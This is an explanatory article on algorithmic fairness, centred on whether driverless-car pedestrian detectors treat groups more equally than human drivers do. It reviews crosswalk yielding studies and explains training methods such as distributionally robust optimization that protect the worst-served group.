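# Do automated systems remove human prejudice or create new disparities?

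## The claim that machines treat people impartially, and how to test it

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make, or help to make, judgements that people used to make alone. They rank job applicants, score a defendant's risk of reoffending, match a face to a photograph and brake for a person in the road. Supporters often argue that a program has no prejudices, so replacing a biased person with a machine gives everyone impartial treatment. Critics answer that machines produce disparities of their own. The dispute began in fields such as courts, lending, hiring and health care and now extends to automated cars. These cars can kill someone if they fail to detect and yield to every class of road user, whatever their skin tone or body size.

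### The case for the machine, and the case against

Some blind passengers say from experience that driverless taxis treat them more fairly than human drivers do. In *I am blind. Self-driving cars like Waymo give people like me independence* (2025), Claire Stanley, who directs advocacy at the American Council of the Blind, wrote that rideshare drivers refuse guide dogs every week, if not every day, despite federal law. Waymo's driverless taxis took her without a struggle, and she praised "a driver that doesn't discriminate, and is never distracted or impaired". The Star's *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone* (2026) quotes her as saying, "When you don't have a driver, there's no driver to say no."

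The broader argument is that a program has no group of its own to favour, does not tire at the end of a shift, and applies one rule to everybody. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving turned the idea of a single rule into policy. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, its guidelines prohibit any classification of people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. Engineers can also run a program on thousands of test cases and then change it, which nobody can do with a driver.

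The economist Sendhil Mullainathan has argued most forcefully that machine bias can be corrected. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares two studies that documented racial injustice, one by employers who received near-identical résumés under the names Jamal and Brendan, and the other by an algorithm that assessed two similarly ill patients, one Black and one white. In the text reprinted by the Deccan Herald, he noted that the résumé study could not show which firm was at fault, and that training people out of implicit bias has a modest effect at best. His team and the health algorithm's manufacturer had each already built a prototype that would correct the algorithm. This is the strongest part of the case for machines because it requires them only to be correctable, not fair at the outset, but it depends on somebody measuring the results for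 each group.

Critics start from where the program's rule comes from. A program trained on human records can reproduce the patterns in them, prejudice included. A camera-based system may detect some people less reliably than others, with no ill will anywhere in the process. Scale matters too: one careless driver endangers the people on that driver's routes, while a fault in a fleet's software meets every member of the affected group wherever the fleet operates. (A repair also reaches the whole fleet, so scale cuts both ways.)

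Removing the driver doesn't remove every possibility of refusal either. In *Gay SF doctor sues Waymo for AI-based discrimination*, Ferrannini reported on Nasser Mohamed, a doctor born in Qatar, who alleges that an AI program flagged him and refused him service because of his Middle Eastern background. Whether or not the allegation is true, a company can screen accounts with or without a driver. Stanley's experience is also that of a passenger, and riding in the taxi doesn't test the pedestrian detector that a blind person crossing in front of it depends on.

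### Basic terms, with an invented example

Suppose engineers test a car's detector at one crossing for a month, during which 1,000 people on foot and 100 wheelchair users move into the car's path. The detector misses 20 of the people on foot and 4 of the wheelchair users. Its miss rate, the share of people present whom it fails to find, is 2% for people on foot and 4% for wheelchair users. The difference between the two rates is 2 percentage points, but the detector misses wheelchair users at twice the rate of people on foot.

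Over the same month, 2,000 people on foot and 200 wheelchair users wait safely at the kerb. The detector wrongly flags 100 of the people on foot and 20 of the wheelchair users as being in the car's path. Its false positive rate, the share of people who should not be flagged but are, is therefore 5% for people on foot and 10% for wheelchair users. A false positive here makes the car stop needlessly, while in face recognition it can lead the police to pursue the wrong person.

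This example shows disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that does not mention a group produces worse results for that group. Nothing in the software refers to wheelchairs. If the engineers had programmed the car to brake later for wheelchair users, that would be disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability.

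American law makes the same distinction but adds a condition. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* that disparate impact statutes bar only "unjustified" adverse effects. In the founding case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job.

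Applying one rule to everybody therefore answers only a charge of disparate treatment. Jung and colleagues point out that programs in lending, medicine and criminal justice rarely take race as an input, so an audit that looks for a direct effect of race will usually, and correctly, find none. Outcomes may still differ between racial groups. Protecting people equally can even require treating some of them differently. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, recommends that automated cars adapt their driving around vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, so that they get the same protection as everyone else.

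### Three separate questions

The example so far does not include human drivers. Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair* opens with Mullainathan's argument that each biased algorithm should make people worry even more about the human decisions it would replace. Testing this requires a human baseline, a measurement of how people doing the same task treat the same groups. Researchers can then distinguish whether the machine treats the groups equally, whether it treats them more equally than humans do, and whether each group is better off in absolute terms.

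Suppose human drivers at the crossing overlook 4% of people on foot and 12% of wheelchair users. The table compares these drivers with three hypothetical detectors. Detector A is the one described above.

| | Missed, on foot | Missed, wheelchair users | Missed, everyone | Equal? | More equal than humans? | Each group better off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4% | 12% | 4.7% | | | |
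| Detector A | 2% | 4% | 2.2% | no | yes | yes |
| Detector B | 1% | 11% | 1.9% | no | no | yes |
| Detector C | 13% | 13% | 13% | yes | yes | no |

For Detector A, the answers are no, yes and yes, so a critic who calls it unequal and a defender who calls it an improvement are both right. Detector C is perfectly equal, but it endangers everyone. Detector B has the lowest overall miss rate of the three, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would choose it. But wheelchair users gain almost nothing from it, and its worst-group error, the error rate for the group it serves least well, is 11%, against 4% for Detector A.

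Even "more equal" needs a stated measure. If Detector A missed 1% of people on foot instead of 2%, the gap would be 3 points against the humans' 8, but wheelchair users would go undetected four times as often as people on foot, against three times with human drivers. (Some measures of fairness cannot all hold at once.)

Policy documents set different tests. According to Hunton's summary, the German guidelines make automated driving ethically required once it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. That condition concerns the total number of accidents, and Detectors A and B would both seem to meet it. Bonnefon and colleagues call for an objective baseline for comparison with conventional cars, and separately recommend redressing unequal risk between classes of road user.

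Baselines are also hard to measure. Jung and colleagues studied 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. A standard analysis, which adjusts for everything the officers recorded beforehand, shrinks the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. Jung and colleagues reject that adjustment because it controls for entries such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but poorly predict whether someone has a weapon. Controlling for the diploma in *Griggs* would be a mistake for the same reason.

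The researchers instead used stops from 2008 and 2009 to estimate each person's probability of carrying a weapon, then compared people of equal estimated risk in stops from 2010 and 2011. They found a gap of about 15 points. The risk estimates are uncertain because officers could find weapons only on people they frisked, so the researchers tested how much errors in the estimates could shrink the gap. It stayed above 7.5 points even with errors as large as those from deleting twenty recorded circumstances of each stop. A machine with a gap of 8 points would look worse than the police under the standard analysis but better under the risk-adjusted one.

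### How a detector turns an image into a decision

Training a pedestrian detector starts with thousands of street photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. Software compares the detector's boxes with the annotators', computes a penalty for the errors (the "loss") and adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce it. The trained detector converts a new image into a set of boxes, each with a confidence score for "person".

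An engineer then has to choose a threshold. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) displayed only detection boxes that scored above 0.85. If a car used that threshold to decide when to brake, it would not brake for a wheelchair user detected with a score of 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would make the car brake for her, but it would probably also brake more often for lampposts it mistook for people.

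To grade a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the annotators'. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, used the customary rule: divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and count the person as found if the result exceeds 50%. With TP for people found and FN for people missed, the miss rate is

miss rate = 1 − TP / (TP + FN) = FN / (TP + FN).

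Li and colleagues compared groups using only missed detections and did not compute false positive rates by group. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so a box that looks like a false alarm may contain a real person whom nobody labelled. A box with no person in it, such as one around a lamppost, also cannot be assigned to an age or skin-tone group.

### Where a disparity can enter

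*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a story of two engineers to show why "biased data", which people often blame for any gap between groups, is too loose a phrase. One engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women than men. The program had too few examples, so the problem eases when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a program that rates women as weaker job candidates. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes, because the program learned from human ratings of candidates and more ratings from the same raters repeat the fault. Those ratings are a proxy, which is an input or training target that stands in badly for what is really wanted, or carries information about a protected trait.

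Disparities can enter an automated system through its data or, separately, through its labels. Even a representative sample can contain too few examples of a group that makes up 5% of the population, and a system trained on accurate records of an unequal world reproduces the inequality.

The training objective is a third source of disparity. Most detectors are trained to minimize total or average error, regardless of whom the errors affect. In the street images that Wilson and colleagues used, lighter-skinned pedestrians outnumbered darker-skinned ones by about 3.5 to 1, so they could have up to 3.5 times the influence on the loss. That imbalance would remain even if both groups were ten times larger, so it is a separate problem from having too few examples. Using a single model for everyone can also do harm. Suresh and Guttag use the example of HbA1c, a blood measure for diabetes. Its levels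 differ across ethnicities and sexes in complex ways, so a single model of complications may not be the best one for any group, even if the data include equal numbers from each.

Sensors limit the information available before any learning starts. A camera records fewer pixels of a small or distant body, and poor light lowers the contrast between a person and the background. After the system assigns confidence scores, a shared cut-off discards more members of a group if that group tends to score lower.

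The last entry point is the place where the system is used. Li and colleagues found so few dark-skinned pedestrians in their European street images that they did not label skin tone in them, so good results on those images would not show how well a detector works across skin tones in Atlanta or Lagos. The use may also change. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, lists the shift from assisting a person to acting alone as a common source of trouble. A detector makes that shift when it is moved from driver assistance to a driverless car.

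Poor testing can leave an existing gap between groups undiscovered, because errors on a group barely lower the overall score when the benchmark includes few of its members.

### Which studies answer which question

No single method covers all three questions.

| Kind of study | What researchers compare | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Field experiments on people | Human responses to similar individuals from different groups | Supplies the human baseline |
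| Mathematical theory | Consequences of a training goal or fairness rule | Which outcomes are possible, not how common they are |
| Detector tests on street images | Miss rates by group | Whether the detector is equal |
| Track tests with dummies | Braking by a complete car | Whether the car is equal, for the dummies used |
| Crash records | Injuries with human and automated driving | Whether people are better off, by group only if the records identify groups |
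| Controlled tests of language models | Answers to one case with the person changed | Whether the model is equal |
| Official face recognition tests | False matches and misses by group | Whether the system is equal |
| Direct human-machine comparisons | Decisions by both on comparable cases | Whether the machine is more equal, and sometimes who gains |

Most of these methods address whether the machine itself treats groups equally, which is the easiest of the three questions to study because it requires no comparison with humans. The hardest question is whether each group is better off, because answering it requires real outcomes, a record of who belonged to which group, and similar exposure to human and automated driving.

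Small groups make any measured comparison less certain. Wilson and colleagues had 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians in their validation images. They calculated that the precision score for the darker-skinned group, on a scale from 0 to 1, could be off by 0.17. To confirm a true gap of 0.05, they would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians. They knew of no academic driving dataset with that many pedestrians who appeared large enough in the images to label.

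## How human drivers treat different pedestrians

Researchers measure the human baseline by counting how often drivers stop for different pedestrians. Some send volunteers of different races or sexes to the same crossing in the same clothes, and others film the public. Both methods measure drivers' decisions to yield. A driver who doesn't stop may still have seen the pedestrian, so a failure to yield is not equivalent to an automated system failing to detect someone.

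### Staged crossings in Portland

Goddard, Kahn and Adkins ran the first experiment on racial bias in yielding in downtown Portland, Oregon, in autumn 2013. *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (2015) analysed 88 crossings and 173 drivers. Six men in their twenties, three Black and three white, took turns at a marked mid-block crossing. They had similar builds and wore the same grey shirt and khaki trousers. Each man stepped up to the kerb as a fresh group of cars approached, turned towards the traffic, tried to make eye contact and waited until a driver clearly gave way. Observers out of the drivers' sight counted the cars and timed the wait.

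Twice as many cars passed the Black men as the White men, and the Black men waited 32% longer. In their 2014 report on the same experiment, the researchers gave averages of 2.02 cars for the Black men and 0.98 for the White men. The average waits were 9.79 and 7.40 seconds, a difference of about 2.4 seconds. Race accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in waiting times.

The first driver to arrive stopped for the white men 56% of the time and for the Black men 49% of the time, a gap that chance could easily produce in so few trials. A clearer difference was that two or more cars went past in 45% of the Black men's crossings, against 22% of the white men's. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers copy the car in front, which would magnify a small initial difference. They also note that Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing. Their volunteers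 stayed on the kerb, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law.

In a follow-up study, *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Kahn, McMahon and colleagues (2017) recruited women as well as men and chose a Portland junction that the city was about to change. In September 2015 the crossing was legal but unmarked. The city then painted stripes, put up signs and added a stop line about ten feet back. The researchers returned in June 2016 with new volunteers. They analysed 319 trials from before the change and 409 from after it.

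| Pedestrians | First car stopped, unmarked crossing | First car stopped, marked crossing | Car stopped past the line, marked crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 7% | 56% | 48% |
| White women | 0% | 62% | 45% |
| Black men | 1% | 46% | 71% |
| Black women | 3% | 51% | 67% |

Before the crossing was marked, a car stopped in only 19% of trials. As with the invented Detector C, the groups fared about equally because the crossing failed all of them. After it was marked, a car stopped in 97% of trials. Every group gained a great deal, but gaps appeared. The first car stopped for 59% of white pedestrians and 49% of Black pedestrians, and for 61% of women and 51% of men.

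These gaps only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a test of all four groups together did not reach it. Waiting times did not differ by race (8.6 seconds for Black men, 7.8 for white men), so the follow-up did not reproduce the most quoted result of the first experiment. The strongest evidence of unequal treatment is that drivers were much more likely to stop past the line, closer to the pedestrian, when the pedestrian was Black, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But one woman made all the crossings by Black women in the second phase, and a car past the line was not necessarily in the crossing.

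In *Walking While Black*, Kahn (2017) argues that drivers act on bias when they feel that stopping is optional, and recommends flashing beacons that make them feel obliged to stop for everyone.

### Mixed results in Las Vegas

Evidence from Las Vegas fits this explanation poorly. *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) describes an experiment in which Courtney Coughenour's team at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) sent two female students, one Black and one white, to a crossing in a richer neighbourhood and another in a poorer one. Observers recorded what drivers did while each woman waited at the kerb, and whether cars still drove through the crossing once she was in their half of the road.

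Drivers in the richer neighbourhood yielded to the white woman at the kerb 47% of the time and to the Black woman 55% of the time, according to UNLV. This gap was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract reports a significant result for the white woman at that kerb, which is easy to misread as a comparison between the two women. Denning explains in *The Role of Race—and Brain Science—in Pedestrian Fatalities* that it compares how often drivers yielded to her there with how often they did in the poorer neighbourhood, where they yielded more.

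The pattern reversed once the women stepped into the road. At the richer neighbourhood's crossing, at least one car drove through during 20.6% of the Black woman's crossings, compared with 2.9% of the white woman's. There was no significant racial difference in the poorer neighbourhood, either at the kerb or in the road.

The sevenfold ratio rests on very few events. Each woman crossed about 34 times in the richer neighbourhood, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drivers less likely to brake for African American pedestrians*, so the percentages represent about seven crossings compared with one. The observers could also see which woman was crossing. The road in the richer neighbourhood had six lanes and a 45 mph limit, while the one in the poorer neighbourhood had four lanes and a 35 mph limit, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of local wealth from the effect of a wider,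 faster road. Still, the racial gap appeared where Nevada law more firmly requires drivers to yield, and not at the kerb, where they have more discretion.

In *Estimated car cost as a predictor of driver yielding behaviors for pedestrians* (2020), Coughenour, Abelar and colleagues then added a Black man and a white man as pedestrians, and chose two crossings on similar roads in areas with similar incomes. Only 28% of the 461 cars they filmed yielded. Drivers yielded to women 31% of the time and to men 24%, and to white pedestrians 31% of the time and to Black pedestrians 25%.

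Neither gap was statistically significant after adjusting for the site, the price of the car and the tendency of drivers at the same crossing attempt to behave alike. The adjusted odds of yielding were 1.06 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.80. That range includes a substantial bias in either direction. Part of the raw gap may come from lost footage. A camera battery failed, leaving no usable video of the Black man at one of the two sites, and drivers at the two sites yielded at different rates. Only the car's price significantly predicted yielding, with the odds falling by about 3% for every extra $1,000.

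### A thousand hours of video in Austin

For *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin filmed the public at two junctions, day and night, for a total of 1,296 hours between April and June 2024. The footage contained 20,995 pedestrian crossings, including 3,124 in which a pedestrian and a vehicle interacted. Trained assistants judged each person's sex, age group and skin tone by eye. They also flagged signs that people associate with homelessness, such as layered clothing, several bags or a shopping cart.

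After discarding incomplete records, the researchers had 2,767 interactions, and drivers failed to yield in 368 of them (13.3%). They fitted a logistic regression, a model that adds up the contribution of each trait to the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.384 + 0.238 (male) + 0.244 (brown or Black) + 0.760 (over 40) + 0.985 (signs of homelessness) + 1.210 (crossing illegally) + …

Here p is the probability that the driver fails to yield. Each bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms cover factors such as the time of day and whether the person crossed in a group. Raising e to the power of a trait's coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the trait multiplies the odds of failing to yield.

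| Pedestrian | Odds ratio | Failure to yield, before adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Male, against female | 1.27 | 14.0% against 12.0% |
| Brown or Black, against white | 1.28 | 16.2% (brown) and 16.9% (Black) against 12.5% |
| Over 40, against young adult | 2.14 | 23.2% against 11.5% |
| Signs of homelessness, against none | 2.68 | 39.7% against 12.7% |
| Crossing illegally, against legally | 3.35 | 34.8% against 12.4% |

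In the model, a driver has an 8.4% chance of failing to yield to a young white woman who crosses alone and legally in the afternoon. The chance is 10.5% for a Black or brown woman in the same position and 13.0% for a Black or brown man. If he also shows signs of homelessness, it rises to 28.6%.

The evidence for the effects of sex and skin tone is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Haddad and colleagues tried many versions of the model and kept variables that passed an 85% confidence level, looser than the usual 95%. Sex and skin tone barely pass the 95% level, and trying many models makes borderline results easier to find. The effect of homelessness is much larger and statistically stronger, but it is based on only about 58 encounters. In the model, the disadvantage for men grows sharply at night, but the night and dawn footage contains only about 60 encounters and nine failures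 to yield.

### Volunteers and passers-by

A staged crossing keeps almost everything the same except the pedestrian. In Portland, the volunteers wore the same clothes, followed the same steps and crossed in varied order, so drivers had little besides appearance to react to. But these studies used few volunteers. The first Portland experiment had three men of each race, and the 2017 Las Vegas study had one woman of each. If one woman walks more briskly or looks at drivers more directly, the effect of her manner will look like an effect of race, and more crossings by the same two women will not solve the problem.

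Video of the public covers thousands of pedestrians, including groups that no experiment here recruited, such as older or homeless people, but they do not all behave the same way. Haddad and colleagues suggest that drivers lose patience with older pedestrians because they walk slowly. If so, the age effect is partly a response to walking speed. The researchers did not measure walking speed, gestures or how hard the car was braking. They did adjust for illegal crossing, which is easier to justify than adjusting police stops for "furtive movements", because someone who steps out against the signal leaves the driver less time. However, the yes-or-no label does not record how suddenly the person stepped out.

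Because the two methods have different weaknesses, agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone. The first Portland experiment and the Austin footage both point to worse treatment of Black pedestrians. So does an observational study of 20 junctions in Wisconsin, which Haddad and colleagues include in their review. The later Portland and Las Vegas results are mixed. A modest racial gap that appears at some crossings and varies from place to place fits these results better than a constant penalty of 32%. The evidence on sex is somewhat more consistent, as most of the studies in the review found that drivers yield more readily to women.

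There is little or no evidence on how human drivers treat several groups of pedestrians. Goddard and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which drivers yielded more often to a pedestrian carrying a cane. An English study in the Austin team's review found no significant difference for people using a wheelchair or walking stick. Neither study supports the assumption that human drivers neglect disabled pedestrians. The Portland experiments and the 2017 Las Vegas study used volunteers of similar or average build, so they cannot show whether drivers treat small or large people differently. Children appear in only 39 of the 17,251 crossings that the Austin team analysed.

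### From yielding to injury, and to machines

A driver who passes someone waiting on the kerb delays that person by a few seconds but does not injure them. Black Americans do die more often as pedestrians than white Americans. Coughenour and colleagues cite age-adjusted rates for 2017 of 2.99 deaths per 100,000 people for Black Americans and 1.83 for white Americans. Researchers have suggested that drivers' failure to yield could contribute to this gap, for example if long waits lead people to make riskier crossings, but none of these studies tracked whether a driver's failure to yield led to a crash.

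Some evidence points to other causes. Denning notes that deaths of minority pedestrians are concentrated in poorer neighbourhoods, whereas the 2017 Las Vegas study found a racial gap in yielding only in the richer of its two neighbourhoods. In Austin the racial gap in yielding did not widen after dark, yet Black pedestrians are over-represented in night-time crashes nationally. Haddad and colleagues suggest that poor visibility, drivers' failure to detect people, worse roads or more time spent near traffic may explain the difference.

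The Austin footage could also become training data. *Using Infrastructure to Boost Safety in a PNT World* (Haddad and Bhat, 2025), a report to the US Department of Transportation, presents the labelled recordings as a resource for training roadside systems that detect road users and predict what they will do. A system that predicts other drivers' behaviour needs to learn which pedestrians they fail to stop for, so that it can anticipate the danger. The risk arises if a car copies that pattern in its own driving.

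Chandra Bhat, who led the project, told Wolman (2025), in *Unyielding Bias*, that a driverless car trained on this footage "would replicate what we're seeing now", yielding less to men, to people with darker skin and to people who look homeless. The team did not train a car to test this prediction, but *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests a related possibility with language models. Bhat's prediction applies most directly to software that learns to drive by imitating people. A detector trained on the same video only to draw boxes around pedestrians does not learn which of them drivers ignored.

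## How training for the average can neglect a small group

Most detectors learn by minimizing their average loss across everyone, an approach called empirical risk minimization. This is a natural goal when the aim is to make the fewest errors overall, but it can still serve a small group badly, mostly because that group's errors add little to the average.

### The average as a weighted sum

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat the people who use a system as a mixture of groups. Let θ stand for the system's adjustable internal numbers, R_k(θ) for the average loss among members of group k, and α_k for that group's share of the data. The average loss is then

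R(θ) = α₁R₁(θ) + α₂R₂(θ) + … + α_K R_K(θ),

where the shares add up to 1. Training changes θ in small steps, each in a direction that lowers R(θ). A group's share multiplies its influence on that direction too, so a step that helps 97% of people slightly and hurts the other 3% badly can still lower the total.

In one example, some users sit at −1 on a number line and others at +1, and the program must give everyone the same answer. If the loss is the squared distance between a user and the answer, and 90% of users sit at −1, the average loss is lowest at −0.8. Each majority user then has a loss of 0.04, and each minority user has a loss of 3.24. If the loss is the plain distance, the average loss is lowest at −1, even when only 51% of users sit there.

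Each group's share depends on how people collected the data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out that in medical records, the shares reflect how often doctors happened to order each combination of tests. In street images, they depend on where and when someone drove the camera car.

### A detector that could miss every child

Li and colleagues labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children in their street images, so children made up 2.9% of the people. One detector, YOLOX, missed 12.64% of the adults and 42.47% of the children. Its overall miss rate was

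0.971 × 12.64% + 0.029 × 42.47% ≈ 13.5%.

The table shows how little the children's results affect that figure.

| | Adults missed | Children missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX as tested | 2,468 | 251 | 13.5% |
| If it found every child | 2,468 | 0 | 12.3% |
| If it missed a tenth fewer adults | 2,221 | 251 | 12.3% |
| If it missed every child | 2,468 | 591 | 15.2% |

Detecting all 251 missed children would lower the overall miss rate by about 1.2 percentage points, about as much as cutting adult misses by a tenth. A version of YOLOX that detected no children would have about the same overall miss rate as RetinaNet, another detector in the same test, which missed 14.36% of adults and 44.33% of children.

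The same problem arises when an engineer has time for only one improvement. Suppose one change would find 60 more of the children, cutting their miss rate from 42% to 32%, and another would find 100 more adults, cutting theirs from 12.6% to 12.1%. An engineer who goes by the total number of people found will choose the change that helps adults.

These test results are only a rough guide to each group's influence on training, which uses a smoother penalty than a count of misses. A badly served group has more influence than its size suggests, because its members produce more of the errors. Children were 2.9% of the people in these tests but 9% of the misses. That is still a weak influence for a group with more than three times the adults' miss rate.

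### Rare cases and hard cases

A model may do badly on a group because the group is rare in the data, because its members are harder to detect, or both. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) separates these causes by splitting the gap in error between two groups into three parts. "Bias", in the statistical sense, is the error from a model too rigid to fit both groups well. "Variance" is the error from learning on a limited sample, and it tends to be larger for a group with few examples. "Noise" is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the same inputs. Collecting more examples reduces the variance, but reducing a group's noise requires measuring additional variables.

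Reweighting compensates for a group's rarity by counting each of its examples more heavily. If each child in the example counted 33 times, children and adults would have equal total weight. Finding every child would then lower the weighted miss rate by 21 points, while the one-tenth cut in adult misses would lower it by 0.6 points. But counting a photograph 33 times adds no information about what other children look like, so new photographs usually help more than heavier weights.

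Neither remedy restores detail that the camera never recorded. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. If an adult 1.75 metres tall takes up 50 pixels at 35 metres, a child 1.10 metres tall takes up 50 pixels at 22 metres. A detector that needs 50 pixels will therefore find the child 13 metres later than the adult, a delay of almost a second at 50 km/h. A sharper camera or an additional sensor would help, as would processing the image at full size if the software currently shrinks it.

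Li and colleagues think the gap between adults and children probably arises because children's bodies are smaller. The children's boxes, and the boxes that the detectors missed, were all at most 400 pixels tall and 200 wide. This pattern supports their explanation but does not show how much of the gap comes from size. A stronger test would compare adults and children whose boxes are equally tall. If the gap vanished, adding thousands more pictures of children to the training data might help little, whereas if it remained, a shortage of examples would become a more plausible explanation.

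### When errors drive people away

A small group can also become smaller. Hashimoto and colleagues studied services that retrain on data from their own users, some of whom leave when the service works badly for them. In their model, the number of users from group k in the next round is

(current users from group k) × (fraction who stay) + (new arrivals),

and the fraction who stay falls as the group's loss rises. The next version of the program then learns from whoever is left.

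A simulation began with two groups of equal size, each gaining 1,000 new users per round, and a program that had similar, high accuracy on both. Random fluctuations made one group slightly smaller. Training then favoured the larger group, more of the smaller group's users quit, and the imbalance grew. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, even though the system had started out fair.

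Their remedy does not require anyone to know who belongs to which group. It uses distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains for the worst case among many possible mixtures of the data instead of the mixture that the engineers happened to collect. In practice, the program ignores every example whose loss is below a cut-off η and squares the excess of the others:

minimize the average of (loss − η)², counting only losses above η.

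A neglected group has many high losses, so it gains influence without a label. In the simulation this kept accuracy at about 80%.

The researchers also tested the method with 1,000 paid online workers, who each used an autocomplete program to retype ten tweets from a set associated with either African-American English or Standard American English. When African-American English was the minority dialect, the method raised median satisfaction among workers typing it from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the program rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for workers typing Standard American English. The researchers simulated later rounds from workers' survey answers about whether they would stay, so the results reflect only one session of actual use.

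The loop fits speech recognition or autocomplete better than pedestrian detection, because a pedestrian is not a customer of the carmaker who can stop using the product. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the high-loss people it picks out may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. The method would also give extra weight to labelling mistakes, such as a lamppost labelled as a person, because they produce a high loss.

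### Training for the worst-served group

If the training data do record who belongs to which group, engineers can minimize worst-group error directly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to do this, called group DRO. It replaces the weighted sum with the largest of the groups' losses:

choose θ to minimize the maximum of R₁(θ), R₂(θ), …, R_K(θ).

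On the number line, this gives the answer 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. The minority's loss falls from 3.24 to 1, but the average loss rises from 0.36 to 1.

Training keeps a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Take a training example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of the example's group by e^(η × loss), where η here is a small number that sets how fast weights change. A bigger loss raises the weight more.
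3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to its group's weight.

Suppose YOLOX's miss rates are used as the losses, both weights start at 0.5 and η is 1. After one update for each group, the children's weight is 0.57. After ten, it would be 0.95 if the miss rates did not change. In real training, the children's loss should fall as their weight grows, so the weight would rise more slowly.

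Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with average training and with reweighting by group size on three datasets. In Waterbirds, a program classifies birds as water birds or land birds, and most of the water birds appear against water. In CelebA, it classifies celebrities' hair as blond or dark, and few of the blond celebrities are men. In MultiNLI, it classifies whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. A program can score well on average in all three by relying on these patterns, but then fail on examples that break them, such as a water bird standing on land.

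| Benchmark | Smallest group in training | Worst-group accuracy, average training | Worst-group accuracy, reweighting | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO | Overall accuracy, average training | Overall accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

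Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Simple reweighting achieved most of that gain on the two image tasks but made results slightly worse on MultiNLI, apparently because training gave too much weight to the rare group and too little to the others.

These gains also depended on keeping the networks from memorizing their training data. A large neural network can get every training example right, which leaves almost no loss in any group, so reweighting the groups has almost nothing to correct. With ordinary settings on CelebA, average training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorization either by stopping training early or by penalizing large numbers inside the network. With the penalty, group DRO reached 86.7%, while average training fell to 37.8%.

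A large network may fit a small group perfectly in training and still misclassify new images from that group, because it has memorized the few examples without learning what they have in common. Even in the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and the penalty, accuracy on the smallest group fell by 15.4 points between training and test images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Adding an allowance for group size, C/√n for a group with n examples, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

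The benchmarks are also easier than recognizing people on a street at night. A water bird on land is fully visible, so a program can recognize it once it stops relying on the background. But a distant child may be too hard to see, however much weight training gives to children.

### Newer tests

Recent studies support the basic result but have found weaknesses. In an income-prediction test in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), a program trained for the average got 8% of cases right in the worst-served group. Group DRO raised this to 56% and a newer variant to 61%, which still left the program wrong about nearly four in ten members of that group.

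The protection may not last if the group itself changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of cases within the minority groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. Most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the method with the highest score on the original images, PDE, saw its score drop by about 34.7%. For a car, a comparable change might be children walking to school in winter coats instead of summer clothes.

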